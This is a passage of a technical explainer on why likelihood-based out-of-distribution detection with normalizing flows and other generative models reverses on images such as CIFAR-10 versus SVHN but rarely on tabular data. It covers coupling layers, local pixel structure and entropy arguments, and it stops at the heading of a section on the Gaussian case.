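# Why likelihood-based out-of-distribution detection succeeds or fails on images, tables and other data

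## Likelihood scores, normalizing flows and the reversal found on images

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same distribution as a model's training data (in-distribution) or from a different one (OOD). It matters because a neural network returns an answer for any input, often with high confidence. For example, a skin lesion classifier will assign a photograph of a shoe to one of its disease categories unless a separate check rejects the image first.

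A generative model is an obvious candidate for that job. It learns the distribution of the inputs, and many kinds assign each input a likelihood, which should be high where training data are dense. A low likelihood therefore seems to indicate that an input is foreign. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the idea to Christopher Bishop, who in 1994 fitted a model to four classes of data, with 16 features per input, and detected inputs from a fifth class by their low likelihood.

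In 2018 two research groups found that likelihood scores can be reversed on images. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) found that such failures are rare on tables of data.

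### The simple likelihood test

Anomaly detection is nearly the same task as OOD detection. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, list "anomaly" as a synonym for an OOD input. Kim and colleagues note a slight difference between the two tasks and then treat them as one. In practice, the difference is mostly in where the foreign data come from. People who work on images usually treat a whole second dataset as OOD, while people who work on tables tend to look for rare bad rows in the same records, such as fraudulent payments among legitimate ones. Those rows can be much more similar to the normal data than a picture of a house number is to a picture of a horse. In both cases, the generative model usually trains on normal data alone, because nobody can collect examples of every fault or fraud in advance.

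The simple likelihood test flags an input as OOD when its uncorrected likelihood falls below a threshold. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes the usual way to set the threshold, which is to score held-out validation data and pick the value that gives an acceptable false alarm rate.

Suppose four in-distribution inputs receive log-likelihoods of −90, −100, −110 and −130, and three OOD inputs receive −105, −140 and −150. If every input below −120 is flagged as OOD, the detector catches the OOD inputs at −140 and −150, misses the one at −105, and wrongly flags the in-distribution input at −130.

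A different threshold would trade misses for false alarms, so researchers prefer a measure that needs no threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. The example contains 4 × 3 = 12 such pairs. Two of the four in-distribution inputs score higher than the OOD input at −105, and all four score higher than each of the other two OOD inputs. The in-distribution input therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

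If the OOD inputs' scores rise to −70, −80 and −95, only one of the 12 pairs is ranked correctly (the in-distribution input at −90 against the OOD input at −95), and AUROC falls to 0.08. This is a likelihood reversal, in which OOD inputs tend to receive higher likelihood than in-distribution inputs and AUROC drops below 0.5, making the test worse than guessing. The score still separates the two groups quite well, but the test rejects the in-distribution group instead of the OOD group.

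### Density and probability

A likelihood is a density, and reading it as a probability causes much confusion. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed one, which a probability cannot. For example, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1 has a density of 10 everywhere in that interval. Integrating the density over a region gives a probability, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) stress in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the density at a single point cannot be interpreted as one.

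With many features, densities can become enormous. *NICE* (Dinh, Krueger and Bengio, 2014) reported an average test log-likelihood of 1,980.5 for images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, with pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1. That is a density of about e to the power 1,980, or a factor of roughly 12.5 per pixel.

Pixel values are whole numbers, and a density model could assign them infinitely high density, so researchers add a little uniform noise to each pixel before computing a density. They usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

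### How a normalizing flow computes a likelihood

Much of the research on reversals uses normalizing flows, because a flow gives its density exactly where some other generative models only approximate it. A flow is an invertible function f, built from neural networks, that maps each input x to a vector z = f(x) of the same length. Training adjusts f until the mapped data roughly follow a standard Gaussian. The likelihood then comes from the change-of-variables formula:

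log p(x) = log g(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Here g is the Gaussian density and J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. The absolute value of its determinant measures how much f stretches volume around x. In one dimension, for example, if f(x) = 2x produces a standard Gaussian, then x has half the Gaussian's spread and twice its density at zero, 2 × 0.399 = 0.798. Without the volume term, a flow could raise every likelihood by squeezing all the data towards the Gaussian's peak. The term offsets that gain because squeezing the data makes the determinant smaller.

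For a picture with 3,072 pixel values the Jacobian has more than nine million entries, and computing such a determinant for every picture would make training hopelessly slow. Coupling layers get round this. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, leaves x₁ alone, and changes x₂ by amounts computed from x₁. In NICE the change is a shift, which makes the layer additive:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ + t(x₁)

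The function t can be any neural network, because inverting the layer never requires inverting t. Since x₁ equals y₁, one can recompute t(x₁) and subtract it from y₂ to recover x₂. The Jacobian is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so its determinant is one and the layer preserves volume. The next layer swaps the roles of the two parts. NICE stacks four such layers and finishes with one learned scaling factor per coordinate. This scaling changes volume by the same amount for every input, so any difference in likelihood between two inputs comes from the Gaussian density at the points they map to.

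Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, added a scale to the shift, which makes the layer affine:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

The log-determinant is now the sum of the outputs of s and varies from input to input. Take x = (1, 3) and suppose the networks return s(1) = log 2 and t(1) = −5. Then y₂ = 3 × 2 − 5 = 1, and the layer maps x to (1, 1). The Gaussian log density there is −2.838, and adding the log-determinant, log 2 = 0.693, gives x a log-likelihood of −2.145.

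This model, RealNVP, was designed for images. Its s and t are convolutional networks, and some of its layers split the image in a checkerboard pattern, so that the networks compute the change to each pixel from the pixels around it. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) kept the affine coupling and added two steps before it: a scale and shift for each channel, and an invertible 1×1 convolution that mixes the channels, which RealNVP only reorders. Both steps change volume by the same factor for every input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Glow reached 3.35 bits per dimension, compared with 3.49 for RealNVP. The early OOD experiments relied heavily on Glow.

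### Entropy, KL divergence and intrinsic dimension

Explanations of the reversal use a few quantities from information theory and geometry. The entropy of a distribution is its average negative log density, which measures how spread out the distribution is. A uniform distribution on an interval of length a has entropy log a, so its entropy falls as the interval narrows and is negative when a is less than one.

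KL divergence measures how badly one distribution describes data from another. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log p(x) − log q(x) over data from P, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Swapping P and Q can change the value. If P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q is uniform on [0, 2], KL(P‖Q) is log 2, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite because half the data from Q fall where p is zero.

Training a flow by maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, because the entropy of the data is constant. The objective averages over training data only, so if the training set contains images of horses and trucks, no term involves images of house numbers. The only constraint on OOD regions is indirect, because the density must integrate to one and so cannot rise everywhere.

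Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which data vary locally. Points on a circle in the plane are recorded with two coordinates but have an intrinsic dimension of one. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 features, Kim and colleagues list estimates of 26 and 11 from two standard methods. These estimates are imprecise, and both methods tend to come out too low when the true dimension is high, but the intrinsic dimension is clearly a tiny fraction of the feature count.

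### Images and tables

An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours is very small but still has 3,072 features, all of them intensities from 0 to 255. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and the content depends on how the pixels are arranged, so shuffling them destroys the picture. Convolutional networks (CNNs) suit this structure because of their inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. They favour relations between neighbouring pixels, a bias called locality.

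Unlike the pixels of an image, the columns of a table often have unrelated types, units and ranges. Such data are called heterogeneous. For example, one row might describe a loan application by the applicant's age in years, income in dollars, home ownership as yes or no, and region as one of a dozen categories. The columns can be reordered without losing information. Tables also tend to be narrow. Most datasets in ADBench, the collection of anomaly-detection benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used, have fewer than 100 features, and correlations between columns are generally weaker than between pixels. There are exceptions, such as genomic tables with many strongly correlated columns. Since a table has no spatial order for a CNN to exploit, the usual choice is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that connects every feature to every unit of its first layer.

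Images and tables differ in feature type, range, order, number and correlation, and people usually model them with different networks. A comparison that doesn't control for these differences is therefore poor evidence for any single cause.

### The discovery

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a reduced version of Glow, small enough for one graphics processor, on CIFAR-10 and separately on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. They then used each model to score test images from its own dataset and images of the same size from another dataset. On the CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while street photographs of house numbers from SVHN averaged 2.389. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so over 3,072 dimensions the average SVHN image had a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than the average CIFAR-10 test image. On the FashionMNIST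 model, clothing images averaged 2.958 bits per dimension and handwritten digits from MNIST averaged 1.833. Histograms showed that the whole foreign dataset was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers cannot explain the averages.

Blank images received the highest likelihoods. The CIFAR-10 model assigned a uniform grey square 0.589 bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood. It assigned random noise 15.773, so noise is easy to detect.

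The effect appeared across datasets and models. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, favored SVHN over ImageNet by a wide margin, and CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100 by a small one. The effect also appeared in RealNVP and in two generative models that are not flows, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder (VAE). PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, while a VAE compresses an image into a short code and yields only a lower bound on the likelihood.

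Nalisnick and colleagues also found that averaging five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN's likelihoods stayed above CIFAR-10's throughout training. The volume term cannot fully explain the gap. In the original Glow, SVHN images mapped to slightly less likely points under the Gaussian, and a larger volume term more than made up for this. But when the researchers replaced Glow's affine couplings with additive ones, which make the volume term the same for every image, SVHN still had higher likelihoods.

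Choi and colleagues independently found the same thing. Their Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, reached an AUROC of only 0.075 against SVHN. Their VAE, trained on FashionMNIST, scored 0.423 against MNIST, a mild reversal. VAEs are less consistent than flows here, since a VAE trained by Morningstar and colleagues scored 0.931 on the same pair, with no reversal. Choi and colleagues traced their poor result to the pixel reconstruction part of the VAE's score, which was about equal for digits and clothes, and fixed it by retraining with a different weighting.

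Later work most often quotes a result from Morningstar and colleagues, in which Glow had an AUROC of 6.4% with CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN as OOD data. In about 94% of pairs containing one image from each dataset, the SVHN house number scored higher than the CIFAR-10 photograph. The problem disappeared when the datasets were swapped, and a Glow trained on SVHN separated the two with an AUROC of 99.0%. Nalisnick and colleagues had already seen this asymmetry with these datasets and with MNIST and FashionMNIST. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found it again in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, using a newer flow and a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps.

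| Training data / OOD data | Glow, Choi and colleagues | Glow, Morningstar and colleagues | Flow, Kamkari and colleagues | Diffusion model, Kamkari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | not reported | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.756 | 0.914 | 0.391 | 0.360 |

The results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN agree despite the different models and the years between them. When models trained on CIFAR-10 are tested on CelebA portraits, however, the results range from a clear success to a moderate reversal. Kamkari and colleagues used a simplified, cropped version of the portraits, which may partly explain the variation.

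Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would not solve the problem, because a detector has to work before anyone knows which foreign data are coming. The flipped test would work very well for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but it would miss all random noise. The same Glow from Morningstar and colleagues gave noise such low likelihoods that the ordinary test detected all of it, with an AUROC of 1.000. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs closely resemble CIFAR-10's, AUROC was 0.520, and neither version of the test would do much good.

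### High density without samples

These models also generate images. A flow does so by drawing z from the Gaussian and running f backwards. The results resemble the training data. Kamkari and colleagues find it puzzling that a model trained on the more complex dataset never generates the simpler foreign images, yet assigns them higher likelihoods than images from its own dataset. They also found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST digits notably higher likelihoods than its own generated samples.

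A model can assign high density to images it almost never generates, because the probability of sampling from a region depends on its volume as well as its density. Imagine a model of a single number that spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1 and the remaining 0.1% over an interval of length 0.00001 near 5. The density in the narrow interval is 0.001 / 0.00001 = 100, about a hundred times the density between 0 and 1. Yet 999 samples in 1,000 come from the wide interval. In 3,072 dimensions, a high-density region can be so small that too few samples come from it to notice. This does not explain why such a region would contain house numbers, which the model never saw in training.

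Researchers have proposed several explanations for the reversal. Kirichenko and colleagues hold that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate instead of what a picture shows, and that those relations carry over to almost any picture. According to Morningstar and colleagues, Ren and colleagues attribute the reversal to background pixels, which confound the score. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute it to the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values, which have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10's. Others give similar explanations based on low entropy or low complexity. Choi and colleagues suspected errors in the learned density, which would show up as disagreement between separately trained models. Density may also be the wrong score even for a perfect model, because in high dimensions typical samples do not lie where density peaks. Le Lan and Dinh, whom Kamkari and colleagues cite, object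 that a ranking by density changes with the coordinates used to represent the data. Kamkari and colleagues themselves point to the lower intrinsic dimension of the foreign images, which lets a model assign high density around them while giving that region almost no total probability. Kim and colleagues, who start from tables, attribute the rarity of reversals there to fewer features and weaker correlation between them.

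## The view that flows learn local pixel structure instead of content

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood training does not determine the density a flow assigns to images from outside the training distribution, and that image flows' bias towards local pixel structure makes that density high.

### What maximum likelihood leaves open

The first half of the argument depends on the following proposition. For any density p bounded above by u, any finite training set, any finite set of foreign points and any number c, however large, there is another density p′ that equals p at every training point and is at least c at every foreign point.

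The proof moves probability around. Draw a small ball around each training point. The balls together hold at most their total volume times u, so shrinking them brings their share of the probability below one half. Keep p unchanged inside the balls and set the density to zero everywhere else, which frees at least half of the probability. Now draw balls around the foreign points with a total volume of 1/(2c) and spread the freed probability evenly over them. The density there is at least ½ divided by 1/(2c), which is c. (If the two sets of balls overlap, smaller ones will do.)

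Since p and p′ have exactly the same training likelihood, maximum likelihood does not favor either. p′ is an absurd model, with zero density on nearly every new photograph of a horse. Held-out images could reveal this flaw, but the proof works just as well with those images added to the training points, so even a good test likelihood cannot rule out high density on house numbers.

Better optimisation would not help either. The solution that maximises the likelihood of the training images puts all its density on them, so it would reject new horses along with house numbers. Real flows are far from that optimum, since they give training and test images similar likelihoods. Their architecture and training procedure determine which of the many other solutions they reach.

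*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a mixture of Gaussians fitted to features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Gradually moving the fitted covariance towards the identity matrix made ImageNet test data less likely under the model but steadily improved detection of out-of-distribution images.

The proposition only establishes what is possible. Whether flows really favour house numbers, and why, depends on what their layers compute.

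### Why predicting pixels raises the likelihood

Kirichenko and colleagues write the affine coupling layer with the shift before the scale, which gives the same family of layers and makes the shift easier to interpret. Writing m for the amount subtracted:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = (x₂ − m(x₁)) · exp(s(x₁))

A large s raises the log-determinant and therefore the likelihood. But it also magnifies the difference x₂ − m(x₁), and values far from zero have low density under the Gaussian. A large s avoids that penalty only if m(x₁) predicts x₂ accurately.

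For a single pixel value that passes straight to the Gaussian, the contribution to the log-likelihood is

s − ½ (x₂ − m)² exp(2s) − ½ log 2π

If the prediction errors have a root mean square of σ, the average contribution is highest at s = −log σ. Halving the errors then adds log 2, or one bit, per pixel value. Nalisnick and colleagues measured a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between SVHN and CIFAR-10, so errors about half as large on SVHN would be enough to explain it. This is only a rough guide, because real flows stack many layers.

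Neighbouring pixels make such predictions easy. Under the standard checkerboard mask, every pixel to be predicted has known neighbours on nearly all sides. The channel masks in RealNVP and Glow have much the same effect, because these models first rearrange the image so that each channel holds a coarser copy of it, which puts a hidden pixel's neighbours in the other channels.

Kirichenko and colleagues plotted m and s for a RealNVP with two coupling layers, trained on FashionMNIST. The model predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although it was trained only on clothes. The scale s was largest in the background and in patches of uniform colour. The first layers of a RealNVP trained on ImageNet also reconstructed celebrity portraits closely, and that model gave both portraits and house numbers higher likelihoods than ImageNet photographs.

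This mechanism accounts for the extreme scores of grey squares, where neighbours predict every pixel exactly, and of random noise, where they predict none. It also suggests why there is no reversal when a model trained on SVHN scores CIFAR-10. The model is fitted to small prediction errors, and the rougher CIFAR-10 photographs produce large ones, which a large scale magnifies.

Layers can also pass information to one another. To show this, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the checkerboard mask with horizontal masks, so that each layer changes one half of the image using only the other half. In a three-layer flow trained on FashionMNIST, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected, but the second and third layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, for digits as well as clothes.

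A network trained on clothes cannot work out the top of a 7 from the original bottom half. Its second layer can still predict the top because the first layer changes the bottom by amounts computed from the top. Suppose the top is 3 and the bottom is 0.2. If the first layer adds ten times the top to the bottom, the bottom becomes 30.2, and the second layer can divide by ten to predict 3.02 for the top. This works for any picture, whether or not it resembles the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation. They observed it with horizontal masks and only conjecture that it happens with the standard ones.

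### Blocking the mechanisms

If these two mechanisms cause the reversal, blocking them should weaken it. The standard RealNVP in these experiments had an AUROC of 0.108 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.063 for CelebA against SVHN. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows that each had eight coupling layers and differed only in their masks.

With the checkerboard mask, the out-of-distribution data had the higher average likelihood in both pairs, as usual. Horizontal masks remove the neighbouring pixels but still allow co-adaptation. They improved the ranking, but the out-of-distribution data still had the higher average likelihood. The cycle mask divides the image into quadrants and changes each one using the previous one, so information about a quadrant must pass through four layers before it can affect that quadrant again. With this mask, the flow trained on FashionMNIST gave clothes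 a higher average likelihood than digits, but the flow trained on CelebA still gave SVHN a slightly higher average than CelebA.

A second intervention added a bottleneck to the networks that compute the shift and scale, so they could no longer copy their input to their output. On FashionMNIST, bottlenecks of 100, 50 and 10 units all gave clothes a higher likelihood than digits. Narrower bottlenecks lowered the likelihood of the digits without changing that of the clothes. With 10 units, the shifts and scales computed for a digit in the middle layers began to look like clothes. On CelebA, bottlenecks of 150, 80 and 30 units improved the ranking, but SVHN again had a slightly higher likelihood.

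The causal evidence is good for greyscale images, since each change moved the result in the predicted direction. It is weaker for colour photographs, where either the changes only partly blocked the mechanisms or something else also contributes.

The flows have the capacity to tell the datasets apart. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of a second until it reached a floor. This separated every pair they tried, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but the separation did not extend to a third dataset. A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and one trained to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN did the same for CelebA. A broader set of negative examples may work better. Kirichenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hendrycks and colleagues trained a PixelCNN to lower the likelihood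 of a huge and varied image collection. CIFAR-10 then received higher likelihoods than every other benchmark dataset.

### How much of the likelihood is local

Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, reached nearly the same view at the same time and measured how much local structure determines the likelihood. They took the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood, estimated the probability of each difference, and summed the log probabilities over the image. This sum had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the likelihoods from Glow. The likelihoods from a Glow trained on separate 8×8 patches, with no information about how the patches fit together, had correlations above 0.95 with those from the original Glow.

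Another of their tests separated texture from content. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. Combining the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another gives a hybrid that looks much more like the image that supplied the phases. But the hybrids' likelihoods had a correlation above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with those of the images that supplied the phases.

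Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images, a broad collection of small pictures, ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. CIFAR-10 averaged 3.41 bits per dimension under the Tiny Images model and 3.40 under the model trained on CIFAR-10 itself. CIFAR-10 is drawn from Tiny Images, but removing its pictures from the Tiny Images training set made little difference.

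Schirrmeister and colleagues tested how much of this is due to convolution by replacing the convolutional parts of Glow with fully connected ones, which have no built-in bias towards neighbouring pixels. For models trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST, AUROC rose from 0.15 to 0.81. Detection improved even though the fully connected model fit FashionMNIST much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9.

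The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of convolution, because the fully connected version also had 8 flow steps per scale instead of 32, and its layers for mixing features kept their random starting values. Removing convolution may also have less effect on colour photographs, where likelihoods from a fully connected Glow trained on CIFAR-10 still had correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 with those from convolutional models. Convolution strengthens the preference for local structure, but removing it evidently does not always prevent reversals, since Kim and colleagues also found them in fully connected flows trained on components extracted from images.

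One way to look for content is to split Glow's likelihood by scale. Glow processes an image at three scales and sets aside half of the remaining variables after each of the first two, so its log-likelihood is a sum of three parts. The first two parts dominate the total. The last part, from a 4×4 grid, depends much more on the training data. Its values from models trained on different datasets had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood. When Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped the last-scale variables of a photograph and an image of a house number, the objects also switched images.

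They also tried subtracting the log-likelihood under a Glow trained on Tiny Images, which should cancel what all natural images have in common. The table gives AUROCs for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is another large photograph collection.

| OOD data | Full likelihood | First scale | Second scale | Last scale | Ratio to Tiny Images model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.135 | 0.929 | 0.939 |
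| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.668 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.703 | 0.565 | 0.828 | 0.892 |

Leaving out the first two scales turns a severe reversal on SVHN into a clear success. The gains on CIFAR-100 are modest, so removing the local part does not by itself make a model good at recognising unfamiliar objects. The ratio also depends on matching architectures. With a PixelCNN as the general model for a Glow, AUROC on SVHN was only 0.166, presumably because the two networks represent the shared structure differently, so it no longer cancels.

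### Local models and the objection that models also learn content

A more direct test uses a model that has access only to local structure. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) restricted a PixelCNN to predicting each pixel from 24 nearby ones, the three immediately to its left and the seven nearest in each of the three rows above. Its samples had plausible texture but no recognisable objects. They compared it with a full PixelCNN in bits per dimension (lower means more likely).

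| Training data | Test data | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

The local model fits foreign images about as well as the full model does, and it wrongly gives them higher likelihood on the same pairs of datasets. Access to the rest of the image therefore helps mainly on the training distribution. Widening the local window from two pixels to five similarly improved the score for clothes from 2.93 to 2.88 bits, but slightly worsened the score for digits, from 1.48 to 1.51.

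Flows also learn some content, as one would expect of a capable model because knowing that a picture shows a horse helps to predict its pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues encoded various images with a RealNVP trained on CelebA, replaced the latent variables for a 10×10 square in the middle with random ones, and decoded the result. A face appeared in the square, even in images from SVHN and CIFAR-10, and the surroundings were almost unchanged.

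Content contributes very little to the total likelihood. In the results from Zhang and colleagues, everything beyond the local window improves the score of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits over 3,072 dimensions. The full model wrongly scores SVHN above CIFAR-10 by an average of 0.99 bits per dimension, or about 3,000 bits. Dividing the full likelihood by the local one isolates the smaller contribution from content, which detects out-of-distribution images well. AUROC rose from 0.113 to 0.969 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, from 0.602 to 0.949 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, and from 0.074 to 1.000 for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

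This does not fully answer the objection. A log-likelihood has no lower limit, so a model that had fully captured what CIFAR-10 contains could penalise a house number by far more than 3,000 bits. The full PixelCNN applies no such penalty. It gives familiar content a slightly higher likelihood than the local model does, but scores SVHN exactly as well. The experiments with negative training show that a flow can learn to penalise unfamiliar content when the objective requires it, but ordinary maximum likelihood does not.

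### Later tests of locality

Kirichenko and colleagues studied flows with coupling layers and only conjectured that their conclusions extend to other flows. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) used a continuous flow, which has no coupling layers and turns an image into noise by solving a differential equation. The AUROC was still only 0.105 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.179 for CelebA against SVHN. A reversal therefore does not require co-adaptation between coupling layers. Local prediction remains a possible explanation, because this flow uses a U-Net, which is largely convolutional.

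Bomatter and colleagues also scored corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 images. These corruptions change the local structure but keep the objects, so they separate the effects of the two quite well. Likelihood detected added Gaussian noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC fell to 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast, so a blurred photograph usually scored higher than a sharp one.

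Whether locality comes from the network is less clear. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) derives the outputs of these models from two assumptions, locality and equal treatment of all positions in the image, and accurately predicts individual generated images. This supports the view that locality comes from an inductive bias of CNNs. However, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) lists a 2025 paper by Lukoianov and colleagues whose title attributes locality in image diffusion models to the statistics of the data. If locality comes from the data, a different architecture would learn much the same thing.

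*Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) describes flows built from transformers as the state of the art in image quality and scalability. A transformer can draw on any earlier part of the image and has no built-in preference for neighbours, but these flows calculate likelihood much as older flows do. *STARFlow* (2025) explains that each layer subtracts a prediction computed from earlier elements and divides by a predicted scale σ, so the log-determinant is minus the sum of log σ. Accurate predictions still allow a small σ and a high likelihood, and in a smooth image the nearest pixels are still the easiest basis for them.

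*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports the same pattern outside images, in recordings of brain activity. Completely flat segments received the highest likelihoods, and resampling normal recordings from 100 Hz to higher rates raised their likelihood, with the largest increase at the highest rate. Such resampling makes consecutive values more similar, so each is easier to predict from the one before.

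### What this view predicts for tables

The columns of most tables can be in any order, so adjacency doesn't help predict a value. A coupling layer can still predict some columns from others, but it has to learn each relation separately. Learning how age relates to income, for example, doesn't help it predict home ownership from region. Kim and colleagues extend the locality argument to tables in this way, and add that the fully connected networks used for tables have a weaker inductive bias than CNNs.

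Detection depends mostly on whether foreign data obey the relations that the flow has learned. Images of house numbers obey the rule that neighbouring pixels are similar, often more closely than the training photographs do. A fraudulent loan application may well break the usual relation between income and the other columns. The large scale that raises the likelihood of smooth foreign images then heavily penalises the application. Suppose a flow predicts standardised income with a typical error of 0.1, so its best scale factor is 10. An application that misses the prediction by 0.5 maps to 5, which lowers its log-likelihood by 12.5 compared with a perfect match.

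Reversals should therefore be rarer on tables, but they can still happen. Some tables have ordered columns, such as hourly readings from a sensor, and the constant readings of a stuck sensor could receive as high a likelihood as a flat stretch of EEG. A forged row would also receive a higher likelihood than most genuine rows if every field held the value predicted from the other fields.

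## The view that simple data receive high density, more so in high dimensions

On the local-structure view, simple inputs get high likelihoods because of how flows process pixels. On a second view, simple data tend to receive high density whatever the model, so even a model with no errors could give higher density to a simple dataset it wasn't trained on than to its own training data.

### The entropy decomposition

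Call the in-distribution data P, the OOD data Q and the model M, with density p_M. If q is the true density of the OOD data, then for any OOD input y

log p_M(y) = log q(y) − log [q(y) / p_M(y)]

Averaging over Q turns the first term into −H(Q), where H is the entropy, and the second into −KL(Q‖M). The same steps give −H(P) − KL(P‖M) for the in-distribution data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, compared the two averages, whose difference is

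gap = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

A positive gap means that in-distribution data have the higher average log-likelihood, as the simple likelihood test requires. For a perfect model, M equals P and the gap becomes KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P). It is negative whenever

H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q‖P)

Further training could not remove such a reversal, because a perfect model already matches the distribution of its training data and the two entropies depend only on the data.

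In the formula, −H(Q) is the highest average log-likelihood any model can give to Q, and KL(Q‖M) is how far M falls short of it. Simple data have a high maximum, but a model's average log-likelihood can still be far below it. For example, a dataset of nearly identical copies of one random noise image would have very low entropy, but a model trained on photographs would give it very low likelihoods because the KL term would be enormous.

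A higher average log-likelihood for OOD inputs does not guarantee that they score higher than in-distribution inputs in most pairs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show when it does, using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. If the OOD average is higher by μ, and the difference in log-likelihood between a random OOD input and a random in-distribution input has standard deviation s, then AUROC is at most s²/μ². For example, if μ is five times s, AUROC cannot exceed 0.04.

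Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms, since entropy is very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, but results from Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their Glow model trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images. No model can average fewer bits than the entropy, so the entropy is at most 2.057 bits per dimension. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.389 bits on the same images, so its KL term for SVHN is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. The table uses each dataset's score under the model trained on it in place of the dataset's entropy.

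| Training data / OOD data | Entropy difference H(P) − H(Q) | KL(Q‖M) | Size of the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 1.407 | 0.332 | 1.075 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 1.696 | 0.571 | 1.125 |

The CIFAR-10 model describes house numbers worse than a dedicated model would, but on these figures the penalty offsets less than a quarter of the entropy difference. The true entropies are probably lower than the figures used for them here, so it is uncertain how much each of the two terms contributes.

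The decomposition does not explain why the penalty is so small. CIFAR-10 contains practically no house numbers, so for a perfect model KL(Q‖P) should be huge, or infinite if the two datasets do not overlap at all. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this point and conclude that poor model fit may be part of the problem. The local-structure view offers a reason for the poor fit, because the rules about neighbouring pixels that a model learns from CIFAR-10 also apply to house numbers and keep the KL term low. The two views are therefore compatible, since low entropy sets a high upper limit on SVHN's average log-likelihood and shared pixel structure brings the average close to that limit.

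### The Gaussian case

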